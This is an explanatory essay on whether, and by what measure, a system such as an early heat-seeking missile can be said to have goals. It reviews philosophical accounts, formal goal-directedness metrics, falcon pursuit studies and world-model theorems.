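Bennett replied that the objection could describe either of two creatures. The first makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus. Bennett sees no strong intuition that this creature is thoughtfully pursuing a goal, and says he would think worse of his theory if it implied that. The second makes one kind of movement in response to a wide variety of clues. It does seem to be pursuing a goal, but no single mechanism links the clues to the movement, so it satisfies the condition. The early missile is like the first creature, since it has one way of steering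 and responds to one kind of clue.

This is a good reply about thoughts and wants, but Peacocke's objection still has some force if we ask only about goals in the narrow sense. A creature with a single method can follow a dodging fly and correct its aim. Its behaviour is goal-directed however few mechanisms it has, and many people would be willing to say on that basis alone that it is after the fly.

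Davidson had a different worry. He thought Bennett had implied that an animal's behaviour could no longer legitimately be explained by thoughts and wants once somebody discovered the mechanism behind it. Bennett replied that Davidson had misunderstood him, because the condition depends on whether a single mechanism exists, not on whether we know about it. The missile therefore fails the condition even if the pilot explaining its behaviour has never heard of proportional navigation.

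The pilot can still be excused for explaining the missile's behaviour by a goal, because the pilot doesn't know the physical explanation and has to make do. Bennett lists this kind of ignorance as one of three possible reasons for explaining behaviour by thoughts and wants, but remarks that it would be a sad day for belief and desire if we could do no better than that. He favours another reason, the unity condition, and rejects outright the third, that physical causes cannot explain some animal movements.

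Bennett also came to think that the unity condition was not enough, because a system might contain many mechanisms that serve one goal by coincidence. He compares this to a man called Joe who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason, all of which happen to have the same system of local government. Knowing about the pattern doesn't help us predict whether he will hate the next city with that system. A goal explains behaviour only if something explains why the system has all those mechanisms, such as evolution, an ability to learn, or a designer who put them there to serve the goal.

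The missile does well on this second requirement. Its designers included the guidance system and the fuze because they wanted it to bring down aircraft. Somebody who knew this could reasonably predict that later versions would have some way to deal with flares. So in Bennett's theory the makers' intentions help justify explaining a device by its goal, whereas Davidson used those intentions to replace the device's goal with the makers' own.

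### What each explanation predicts

The table compares two people watching an early heat-seeking missile. One knows only that the missile is trying to hit the aircraft, and the other knows how the seeker moves the fins.

| Event | Prediction from the goal | Prediction from the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft turns | The missile turns after it | The missile turns after it, at a rate one can calculate |
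| A gust pushes the missile aside | It gets back on course | It gets back on course, unless it corrects too strongly or too late |
| The aircraft drops a flare | The missile ignores the flare | The missile may follow the flare |
| The engine goes cold | The missile keeps after the aircraft | The missile may lose its signal |
| A missile of unknown type appears | It chases the aircraft | None, until somebody finds out how it steers |

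Explaining the missile by a goal works well in the first two rows of the table and badly in the next two. These failures matter to pilots, who can use flares to escape. Smithsonian Magazine reports that military fleets rely far more on infrared jamming than on flares. Someone who assumed that the missile rationally pursues aircraft would not think of either defence.

We could keep the goal-based explanation by adding a false belief. Dennett's stance allows for misinformation, so we can say that the missile still wants to hit an aircraft and has mistaken the flare for one. This explains the failure afterwards, but to predict it we need to know which things the missile will mistake for aircraft. If we add the sun, hot ground and bright clouds, we end up saying that the missile believes anything hot enough in front of it is an aircraft, which is a description of the seeker in terms of belief.

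A commenter on *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter about whether a system "is" an agent*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, makes the same point about AI systems. If we require an explanation by goals to keep predicting correctly in situations unlike those we have observed, the commenter notes, it would have to match the actual causes of the behaviour as closely as possible.

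Explaining the pursuit by a goal has a real advantage in the last row of the table. Some missiles use pure pursuit, others use proportional navigation, and a hostile pilot might pursue the aircraft too. These pursuers don't all share a single mechanism, although each may have one of its own. A pilot who doesn't know what is following him can still predict that turning away once will probably not be enough to escape. Bennett's condition applies to one system at a time, so this advantage doesn't count under it, but it is a large part of why the word "goal" is useful.

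The engineer can also use the goal to make some predictions faster. Suppose she wants to know whether the missile will hit an aircraft that turns twice and then climbs. With the guidance rule, she has to calculate the whole flight step by step. If she already knows that the missile usually hits aircraft that fly like this, she can say at once that it will probably hit. This prediction is less reliable than the calculation, and it won't tell her where the missile will be after three seconds.

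Whether Tegmark's step holds therefore depends on what "economical" means. If the most economical explanation is the shortest one that covers all of the missile's behaviour, the step fails, because the guidance rule is about as short as the goal and predicts that behaviour more accurately. If it is the one that needs the least knowledge and calculation to answer a particular question well enough, the step holds for the pilot, who wants to know whether the missile will keep chasing him. It holds for the engineer only when she asks where the missile will end up and can accept a rough answer.

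Tegmark's definition of goal-oriented behaviour fits the second meaning better, because it depends on which explanation is easier, and that varies with who is explaining. The drawback is that, according to step 3, the same missile could have a goal for the pilot and none for the engineer. Dennett could accept this, since he said in 1971 that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to somebody's strategy for predicting it. Tegmark could avoid it by specifying whose knowledge and which questions count, or by ascribing the goal because the missile's behaviour is goal-directed, which is equally true for the pilot and the engineer.

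## Formal measures of goal-directedness applied to the missile

Some AI researchers have tried to calculate whether a system's behaviour is best explained by a goal. Two of their measures start from Dennett's idea that we can ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict it. The earlier measure compares the goal with a mechanical rule, and the later one compares it with pure chance.

### Agent or device

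Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, imagine an observer who sees only a system's inputs and outputs. The observer considers two kinds of explanation. If the system is a *device*, it follows a rule that links inputs to outputs. If it is an *agent*, it chooses its outputs to achieve a goal. The observer works out how probable the outputs were under each explanation and combines the results with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence:

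P(agent) = G / (G + R)

P(agent) is the probability that the system is an agent, given what the observer has seen. G is the probability that an agent would have produced these outputs from these inputs, and R is the probability that a device would have. The formula is this simple because the observer starts by considering an agent and a device equally likely.

R is the average probability of the outputs under the rules the observer considers, weighted by how much weight the observer gave each rule in advance. G is the same kind of average over possible goals. For each goal, Orseau and colleagues assume that the agent usually picks one of the best actions but sometimes makes a mistake.

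They tested the formula on a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. Under each possible rule, the triangle's next move depended on its previous move and on what was directly in front of it.

| Path of the triangle | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles | Device, by more than 200 million to one |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device |
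| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent, by about 900 to one |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent |
| Sets off for one balloon, then goes to another | Agent if the observer allows for changes of goal, otherwise device |
| Moves at random | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The last two verdicts depend heavily on the observer's assumptions. The path that changes direction is the same in both cases, and only the list of explanations differs. The random path fits both kinds of explanation badly, but the formula allows only those two, so it selects the one that fits less badly.

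The magenta balloon case does not clearly support Tegmark, although a heat-seeking missile also goes more or less straight to its target. The rules in this experiment could respond only to the square in front of the triangle, so they did not include "move towards the magenta balloon". A missile's seeker detects heat from far away, so a fair comparison would have to include the rule that connects the seeker to the fins.

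For example, suppose a tracker can turn left or right, and heat appears on either side at random. The observer considers four rules (always turn left, always turn right, turn towards the heat, turn away from it) and two goals (reach the heat, avoid it). The rules have equal weights, as do the goals, and we ignore mistakes. Once the tracker has turned towards heat on both sides, only one rule and one goal still fit. R is therefore 1/4 and G is 1/2, so the probability that the tracker is an agent is 2/3. If the observer had considered eight goals and only one fitted, G would be 1/8 and the probability 1/3. More correct turns would change neither probability, because the remaining rule and goal predict the same turns.

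One less arbitrary way to choose the weights could be to give shorter descriptions more weight. Orseau and colleagues discuss this option and warn that if long calculations count against a device but an agent's planning does not count against the agent, everything may look like an agent. They therefore suggest an extra penalty on goals. They accept that the final probability is subjective and reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

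They also place the thermostat on the borderline, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The missile belongs there too, since its guidance rule is about as short as its goal. They contrast the thermostat with the neural network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. This network also only reacts to its input, but describing it as a mechanism takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A system can therefore count as an agent by this measure without doing any planning.

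### Scoring a goal against chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. They express the goal as a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. They then build a family of model behaviours, one for each level of success at the goal, from the worst possible to the best. Each model is as random as it can be while still reaching its level, so it assumes nothing about the system except the goal and a degree of skill. The score is:

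Score = max over m of the average of Σ [log m(choice | situation) − log(1/n)]

- m is one of the model behaviours, and "max" means that we use the one that predicts the system best.
- m(choice | situation) is the probability that the model gives to the system's actual choice, given what the system could observe when it chose.
- n is the number of options, so 1/n is the probability that random guessing gives to each.
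- Σ adds up the results for all the decisions in a run, and the average is over the runs that the system actually produces.

The score is in bits if the logarithms are to base 2. A score of 1 bit for a decision means that the actual choice was twice as probable given the goal as it was by chance. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so 1 bit is about 0.69 on their scale.

They tried the measure on a 4-by-10 grid in which a simulated agent has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. As they made more of its moves random, its score for this goal fell from 2.4 to almost zero. In a second experiment, they used agents that behaved optimally but enlarged the target from one square to four. The score for reaching the target fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. They explain the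 general decline by saying that more behaviours do well when a goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that the system was pursuing it. By the same reasoning, a missile that hits a small aircraft flying alone gives better evidence of a goal than one that hits any of many aircraft.

The score also increases with the number of decisions. A thermostat that switches correctly all winter could therefore get a higher total than a missile that flies for twenty seconds, so it is fairer to compare scores per decision.

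### The left-right tracker

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate their measure with a mouse that has cheese on its left or its right with equal probability. The tracker faces the same choice, with heat in place of cheese. A tracker choosing at random would pick each side with probability 1/2, and −log(1/2) is 1 bit.

If the tracker always turns towards the heat, the best model predicts every turn with probability 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the score is 0 + 1 = 1 bit per decision, the highest possible with two options.

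If the missile turns the correct way 90 per cent of the time, the best model assigns the correct turn a probability of 0.9. The average logarithm is 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1, or about −0.47, and the score is about 0.53 bits. If the tracker detects nothing and the missile turns at random, the best model predicts no better than chance and the score is 0.

| Tracker | Goal we test | Bits per decision |
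|---|---|---|
| Always turns towards the heat | Reach the heat | 1 |
| Right 90% of the time | Reach the heat | 0.53 |
| Right 80% of the time | Reach the heat | 0.28 |
| Blind, and guesses | Reach the heat | 0 |
| Always turns left | Reach the heat | 0 |
| Always turns left | Turn left | 1 |
| Always turns away from the heat | Reach the heat | 1 |

The tracker in the last row always turns away from the heat, yet it gets a positive score because the family of models in the definition includes those that do as badly as possible. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a tracker a negative score instead. They keep the simpler version because it measures how unlikely it is that the tracker's performance was an accident, and a tracker that always turns away is clearly not doing so by accident.

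A more serious weakness is that the tracker that always turns left gets a perfect score when we test the goal of turning left, even though it could be a machine with a jammed fin. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any system without randomness is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so they advise measuring goals over other things, such as where the system ends up.

### Different machines and different goals with the same score

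Suppose one tracker has a two-line rule that turns it left if the heat is on the left and right otherwise. A second tracker has a planner that uses a map to predict where each turn would lead, then chooses the one that ends at the heat. If both always turn the correct way, both score 1 bit, because the formula uses only the trackers' choices and the situations in which they made them.

A high score does not settle Tegmark's claim about economy. It shows that the goal predicts behaviour better than a coin toss, but not whether the goal is a better explanation than the engineer's two-line rule, which predicts just as well. *Agents and Devices* does compare the two kinds of explanation, but its result for the tracker depended on how many goals the observer had thought of. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) goes further,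 using the thermostat, which reacts but cannot evaluate alternatives, to argue that behaviour alone is not enough to decide whether something is an agent.

Two goals can also get the same score. If all the heat in a test comes from aircraft, "reach the heat" and "reach the aircraft" require the same turn every time, and both score 1 bit.

Flares should separate these two goals. Suppose that in one trial out of ten, a flare hotter than the engine burns on the opposite side from the aircraft, and the tracker turns towards the flare. The tracker still scores 1 bit for "reach the hottest thing". Its score for "reach the aircraft" depends on what we count as its inputs. If they include which side the aircraft is on, the tracker makes the wrong choice one time in ten and scores 0.53 bits. If the only input is which side is hotter, turning to that side is the best strategy available, since it leads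 to the aircraft nine times out of ten. The tracker then scores 1 bit for "reach the aircraft", even though it turns towards every flare.

The shorter list of inputs describes an early seeker better, because the seeker detects only heat. With this list, the score for the aircraft would fall to 0 if flares appeared in half of the trials, even though the tracker had not changed. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their score applies to the situations tested and may change in others. They suggest that deliberately changing a system's circumstances could help separate true goals from spurious ones.

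### Allowing for ability and mistaken beliefs

A tracker that turns the wrong way one time in ten might have a noisy seeker and do as well as anything could with it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including MacDermott's, fail to separate goal-directedness from ability. They propose:

GD = (E − E₀) / (E* − E₀)

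The score is (E − E₀) / (E* − E₀), where E is the system's average performance, E₀ is the performance of random choices, and E* is the best performance possible with the system's abilities. Here random choices turn the tracker the right way half the time, so E₀ is 0.5. If noise limits the tracker to turning the right way 90 per cent of the time and it reaches that limit, it scores (0.9 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 1. If its seeker is perfect but it still turns the right way only 90 per cent of the time, it scores 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If it could always reach the heat but always turns away, it scores −1.

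Everitt and colleagues designed this measure for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They gave eight models available in early 2025 tasks such as building the tallest possible tower from a few blocks whose heights the models could measure only roughly. They also tested the skills involved separately to estimate how well each model would do if it used them fully. Most of the models did worse than estimated, and they often took too few measurements to judge the blocks' heights well.

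An early missile doesn't underuse its abilities in this way, so it would presumably score close to 1, as would a working thermostat. For a blind tracker the formula gives 0/0, because the tracker can do no better than guess. The measure is useful for assessing how fully a system uses its abilities to pursue a given goal, but it requires the goal to be specified in advance.

A system can also fail to reach its goal because it represents its surroundings inaccurately. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a text map of a maze and asked it to move to a goal square. They trained a second, smaller network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions had only about 70 to 75 per cent of squares correct, but they usually placed the model and the goal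 in roughly the right area. On average, about 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right in the reconstructed maze.

This resembles the way the tracker pursues flares, responding correctly to the signal its seeker detects even though the source is not an aircraft. The evidence is weaker for the language model than for the missile. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity, its moves did not reliably change, so they could not show that it was using the map they had found. With a missile, an engineer can feed a false signal into the guidance system and watch the fins respond.

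### How finely to specify a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of this kind can be objective. Their main reason is that we can always describe a goal in more detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or save it for later. Each extra condition gives a slightly different goal, and there is no general way to tell which the mouse has.

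As with the missile's candidate goals, more tests can rule out some possibilities, but several will always fit. The objection matters less if we only want to predict what the missile will do within a certain range of conditions, because we don't need to choose between goals that predict the same behaviour throughout that range.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue against trying to identify a system's goal by looking inside it, because very different mechanisms can produce the same pursuit and part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse may be searching for cheese while it is aware only of looking for something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance.

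This experiment only weakly supports their conclusion. The program may have been bad at reading the numbers, as they acknowledge, and other methods might succeed. The missile is a better example for them because we understand its wiring completely and still can't tell from it whether to call the missile's goal "heat" or "aircraft".

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that MacDermott's measure can't distinguish pursuit from random wandering when every behaviour is equally good, as when there is no cheese or the mouse will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes. The measure gives 0 in such cases, and would also give 0 for a tracker with equal heat on all sides. This seems reasonable if we treat the score as evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues do, since they say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

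The objection about other agents is harder to answer. The measure treats everything around the system as random, but a pilot watches the missile and turns in response to it. Rajcic and Søgaard show that when two mice react to each other, the calculation soon becomes unmanageable, because each mouse's best move depends on how the other will respond. An early missile doesn't predict what the pilot will do, so we could still score its steering against recorded flights. If a pursuer did predict the pilot's response, scoring it this way would leave out part of what we wanted to measure.

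They accept the measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures where those assumptions are appropriate. But they reject the idea that a score measures a property the system has independently of the model we use to describe it.

### Boundaries and frames of reference

Before we can score a system's goal-directedness, we have to decide what belongs to the system. Samengo (2017) argues in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* that this decision can determine whether there is a goal at all. Goal-directed systems reach the same end from many starting points, so their entropy falls, which here means that the range of states they might be in narrows. But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so information about the starting point can't disappear and must go somewhere outside the system.

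Her example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that guards a small door between two chambers of gas. It lets molecules pass from right to left but not back, so all the gas ends up on the left. If we look only at the gas, it seems to have the goal of shrinking. If we include the demon and its memory, which records where each molecule came from, the entropy stays the same and the apparent goal disappears.

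The missile's flight has a similar structure. Missiles that start from many positions all end up at the aircraft, but the differences between their flights remain as traces in the exhaust and the disturbed air. If we count the exhaust and the air as part of the system, the range of possible states has not narrowed.

However, by the same reasoning, a marble in a bowl has a goal, because friction carries away the information about its starting point as heat. Samengo accepts that any system whose entropy falls can be given a goal, but adds that observers don't always ascribe one. They do so when the real source of the order is hidden or too hard to represent, and when the simpler description still predicts well enough. If the demon worked only some of the time, the description "the gas wants to shrink" would sometimes predict wrongly.

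*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) extends the point beyond boundaries. On the account it uses, an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to that goal. The paper argues that we can judge each condition only relative to a choice we make, and it calls the four choices together a *reference frame*. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, unless we adopt some principle that excludes such trivial goals. Similarly, a missile adapts in a frame where it is enough that its turns change with its input, but not in one where the rule connecting input to turn must also change.

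The name suggests a comparison with physics, where a passenger on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the ground. Physicists have exact rules for converting one description into the other, so speed is not just a matter of opinion. Abel and colleagues do not have such rules yet. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave it to later work to define frames formally and find a way of choosing between them.

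Later papers disagree about how much freedom the observer should have. *A Matter of Time* (2026) warns, much as Nagel did about the marble, that flames, hurricanes and thermostats could all count as agents if an observer only has to identify a state that a system prefers. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) treats the observer's choices as part of the model and compares systems only when those choices are the same. This can work for the tracker, since two observers who agree on the inputs, the goal and the set of trials will both give 1 bit to a tracker that follows the heat and 0 bits to the same tracker with a cap over its seeker.

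## What separates tracking from general agency

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo going to Juliet. Both move in a straight line if nothing is in the way, but they respond differently to obstacles. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against it and never pass round its edge, whereas Romeo, blocked by a wall, soon climbs it or finds another way to Juliet. James made the same contrast between air bubbles and a frog at the bottom of a pail of water. When an upturned jar full of water blocks their way to the surface, the bubbles stay trapped under it, while the frog explores until it swims down and out under the rim.

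The heat-seeking missile is more flexible than the filings but less flexible than Romeo. It changes course when the aircraft turns, but it would fly straight into a huge steel net hung in its path if the holes were wide enough to let the heat through. To go around the net, the missile would have to turn away from its collision course for a while, and its guidance system corrects that kind of turn. Romeo has to walk away from Juliet to reach the gate, and the frog has to swim away from the air. Negative feedback can't produce such a detour if all it does is reduce the gap it measures.

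James concluded that pursuing future ends, and choosing means to reach them, is the mark of a mind. But a detour around an obstacle is weaker evidence of this than it looks. James himself reports that frogs often still found their way out from under a glass bell after the physiologist Goltz had removed their cerebral hemispheres. A robotic vacuum cleaner that backs off and turns whenever it bumps into something will also get round a chair eventually. So when Romeo, in James's example, gets past a wall to reach Juliet, the detour alone doesn't show whether he planned his route or found it by chance.

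A lover like Romeo has six abilities that the missile lacks. He can choose or revise his goal, use varied means, plan with a model of the world, learn from experience, weigh several goals and form instrumental subgoals. *General agency* draws on all six, since it is the capacity to pursue many different goals by many different means with the help of a model of the world.

### A falcon that steers like a missile

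A peregrine falcon steers much as a guided missile does, so the steering rule can't be what makes the falcon more of an agent than the missile.

Brighton, Thomas and Taylor (2017), in *Terminal attack trajectories of peregrine falcons*, fitted eight captive peregrines with small cameras and GPS receivers that recorded their position five times a second. A falconer threw a lure into the air in some flights, and a small remote-controlled aircraft towed one along an unpredictable path in others. The researchers got good GPS data for 55 attack passes, 33 at stationary targets and 22 at moving ones.

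They then simulated each pass. The simulated bird started with the real bird's position and velocity and flew at the real bird's speed, but a guidance law determined all its turns. One law was proportional navigation, and the other steered towards the target's current position, as in pure pursuit. A law succeeded if it reproduced at least the last two seconds of the attack with an average error below 1 per cent of the distance flown. Proportional navigation succeeded in 46 of the 55 passes and the other law in 35. Where both succeeded, proportional navigation generally reproduced a longer part of the flight.

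The falcons turned a median of 2.6 times as fast as the line of sight rotated, slightly below the three to five times usual for guided missiles. Their median is close to 3, the value that in theory takes the least steering effort against a stationary target. A lower multiplier amplifies perceptual errors less and tolerates delays better, so it suits an animal that flies more slowly than a missile and probably measures less precisely.

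These results cover only the final phase of each attack, not how the falcon decided to attack. A good fit also doesn't prove which object a bird is following. *Raptors avoid the confusion effect by targeting fixed points* analysed 62 attacks by hawks on a swarm of bats. Proportional navigation fitted best of three laws on the assumption that each hawk steered after the bat it tried to grab, but a test of that assumption found no evidence that the bat's movements had influenced the hawk's steering. This is less of a worry for a falcon chasing a single lure.

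The same law can also serve different goals. *Gap selection and steering during obstacle avoidance in pigeons* reports that the law is the best model of how pigeons steer between obstacles, with the middle of the gap as the target. These pigeons aren't hunting anything, so we can't identify an animal's goal from its steering alone.

### Choosing or revising the goal

A system can revise its goal if it can give up one outcome and pursue another. We can test this by removing the reason for the pursuit halfway through, or by offering something better. Suppose a pilot fires a heat-seeking missile and then learns that the aircraft ahead is friendly. An early missile cannot receive this news or act on it. A flare can draw the missile away, but that doesn't change its goal, because the missile keeps a signal centred both before and after the flare appears.

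The falcons passed this test. Brighton, Thomas and Taylor did not encourage them to hunt, but the cameras recorded 12 unsuccessful hunts of live prey, including crows and a duck. They also recorded two territorial encounters. Defending a territory is a different end from getting food, which counts against the objection that the falcon, like the missile, simply follows whatever produces the right signal, and that a duck produces a stronger one than a lure.

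Choosing a goal is different from accepting one. *What is an intelligent system?* (Molina, 2026) describes intelligent systems as agents that carry out tasks for a user. For example, a passenger gives a self-driving car a destination, and the car works out how to get there. The car doesn't choose where to go, but it can accept a new destination during the journey. The early heat-seeking missile can't accept a new goal in flight.

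US military policy also distinguishes weapons by who selects the target. The January 2023 version of the Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons called a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The directive counted homing missiles as semi-autonomous, even those that lock on after launch, as long as the operators' procedures make it likely that the seeker will find only the selected targets. The early Sidewinder clearly fits the semi-autonomous category because the pilot pointed it at its target, even though it steered itself all the way there.

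### Using varied means

A system uses varied means if it can reach the same outcome by different kinds of action. The test is to block one kind of action and see whether the system tries another. A heat-seeking missile can turn by many different amounts, but turning is its only response to the aircraft. If its fins jam, it has no other way to steer.

James describes a version of this test. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If he then amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes thought a mere mechanism couldn't do this, because a shotgun's right trigger never fires the left barrel, even when the right one is empty. James reported their reasoning without deciding whether it was sound. But an engineer could build a machine with a spare arm that moves whenever the main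 one fails, and we wouldn't credit it with much of a mind. The test is more convincing when a system can replace more of the means it uses, particularly if neither its makers nor evolution prepared it for the loss.

Four of the falcons' 12 hunts began with a stoop (a steep dive) and eight with a level chase, one of them from a perch. After a failed attack, the birds usually made a series of low swoops. One peregrine chased a duck through the air and then swooped at it four times. Proportional navigation alone reproduced a hairpin turn that one falcon made after missing a lure, so coming back for another pass needs less ingenuity than it seems to. The guidance law doesn't explain why a hunt begins with a dive or a chase, because it describes only a later part of the flight.

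### Planning with a model of the world

To plan, a system needs a *world model*, which it uses to predict the results of actions it has not yet taken and choose between them. We could test whether Romeo has one by closing his usual road and showing him a map of the streets. If he takes a good new route at the first attempt, he probably planned it. The missile would fail any test of this kind because its circuits only compare where the heat is with where it was a moment ago.

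The missile doesn't need a model of its surroundings to track an aircraft. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, meaning that a machine can keep sensing its surroundings instead of representing them. The missile, for example, never has to predict the aircraft's next turn if it can respond to it quickly enough. Brooks thought all intelligent behaviour could arise this way.

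*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a general agent must have a model of its surroundings. The proof concerns an agent that we can give many different goals, each made up of steps to complete in order, such as fetching a key, then opening a door, then reaching a window. If the agent does well enough at all such goals up to a certain length, we can work out from its choices alone how its surroundings respond to its actions.

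The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a door sometimes sticks when a robot pushes it, and we want to know how often it opens. We ask the robot to press a blue or red button and then push the door 100 times. It succeeds if it pressed blue and the door opens at most 60 times, or if it pressed red and the door opens more than 60 times. A capable robot presses the button that gives it the better chance. We repeat this with 61, 62 and so on in place of 60. If the robot switches from red to blue at 70, we can infer from its choices alone that the door probably opens about 70 per cent of the time.

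Richens and colleagues also calculated how accurate the recovered model must be:

error ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

- p is the true probability that an action has a certain result, such as the door opening.
- n is the greatest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle, and must be more than 1.
- δ is the agent's greatest failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best agent would.

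For example, suppose a result happens half the time. If a perfect agent can handle goals of up to 51 steps, the error in estimating that probability from the agent is at most 0.1. With 201 steps, it is at most 0.05. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best one has to handle goals of 101 steps to keep the error within 0.1.

The theorem assumes that the surroundings have a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the complete state and chooses without randomness. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed the last two assumptions. For agents that choose partly at random, his version requires a failure rate below one half and gives a less accurate model. He also showed that the agent needs to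 be able to achieve far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

Richens and colleagues tried their method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

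The result is more modest than the title suggests. It shows that an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model, but not that the agent uses a model to plan. The agent may also know little about rare events. The meaning of "model" is unsettled too. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that some people would find an implicit model in any rule for choosing actions, which would include the missile's guidance rule.

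Richens and colleagues argue that a theorem Conant and Ashby published in 1970 shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller responds to each state in a fixed way. That response could be the same for every state, as with a jammed missile fin, which we wouldn't call a model of anything. People often take the theorem to mean that a good controller must be a model of whatever it controls, which would seem to support this loose definition.

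The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't apply to the missile, because the missile pursues only one thing and so can't be offered a choice between two bets. They also proved that an agent doesn't need a world model if it only has to be good at goals it can reach with its next action. This fits the missile reasonably well, since its fins respond only to the present signal and many such responses together produce the hit.

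### Learning from experience

A system learns if the results of its past actions change how it responds later. If we mounted a seeker and its fins on a workbench and exposed the seeker to a flare a hundred times, resetting it after each trial, the fins would respond the same way the last time as the first. The Sidewinder got better at rejecting flares only because engineers studied its failures and built new versions.

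There is some evidence of learning in falcons, though less than their steering might suggest. In *Attack behaviour in naive gyrfalcons is modelled by the same guidance law*, Brighton, Chapman and colleagues (2021) studied captive gyrfalcons, close relatives of the peregrine, as they chased a flying target for the first time. Proportional navigation successfully modelled 18 of 20 flights, so the birds probably inherit the law, much as a missile leaves the factory with its guidance rule. The gyrfalcons' median multiplier was 1.2, compared with 2.8 for experienced peregrines. In simulations of four of the flights, the gyrfalcons would have caught the target sooner with the peregrines' multiplier.

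The two groups were different species, so comparing them can't show that practice raises the multiplier. Gyrfalcons may do well with a low multiplier because they often chase prey until it tires. Among the six gyrfalcons with suitable data from two flights, the researchers found no consistent change from the first to the second. Better evidence that practice matters comes from falconers, who commonly train gyrfalcons to stoop, although wild ones rarely do. The researchers also say that naive birds tend to fly directly at their prey, whereas experienced birds seem to anticipate what it will do.

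### The causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) similarly defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A policy is a rule that connects what the system observes with what it does. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change shape if the pipe were wider.

The main example is a mouse on a patch of ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. There is a 90 per cent chance that the cheese is on the right. The mouse goes the way it intends 75 per cent of the time and slips the opposite way the other 25 per cent. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent. If it tries to go left, its chance is 30 per cent, so it should go right.

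If the ice changes so that the mouse slips the wrong way 75 per cent of the time, trying to go right gives it only a 30 per cent chance of success, while trying to go left gives it 70 per cent. Once the mouse learns about the change, it will start trying to go left. Its decision therefore depends on what its actions lead to, which makes it an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition.

Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat by imagining a heater that cools the room instead of warming it. The thermostat would keep switching the heater on when the room was cold, making it colder. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built it differently. The researchers conclude that the thermostat is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is.

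We can do the same to a missile by crossing the wires to its fins, so that the signal for a left turn produces a right turn. Suppose the missile uses pure pursuit and the heat source is 10 degrees to the left. The missile turns right, and the heat source is now 14 degrees to the left. The larger error makes it turn right more sharply, and the angle grows to about 20 degrees. Its seeker registers the growing angle, but no part of the missile can use this information to reverse the steering rule.

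The engineers at China Lake, by contrast, would have looked for the fault and rewired the next missile if a test missile had turned away from the heat. They chose the guidance rule because it turns the fins in the direction that brings the missile closer to the heat. Under Kenton and colleagues' test, the missile together with its designers therefore counts as an agent, which makes more precise the idea that the missile has only a *derived goal*.

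General agency would require the missile to change its rule for turning when the effects of its turns changed, as in the stricter of Abel and colleagues' frames of reference. Turning when the aircraft turns isn't enough.

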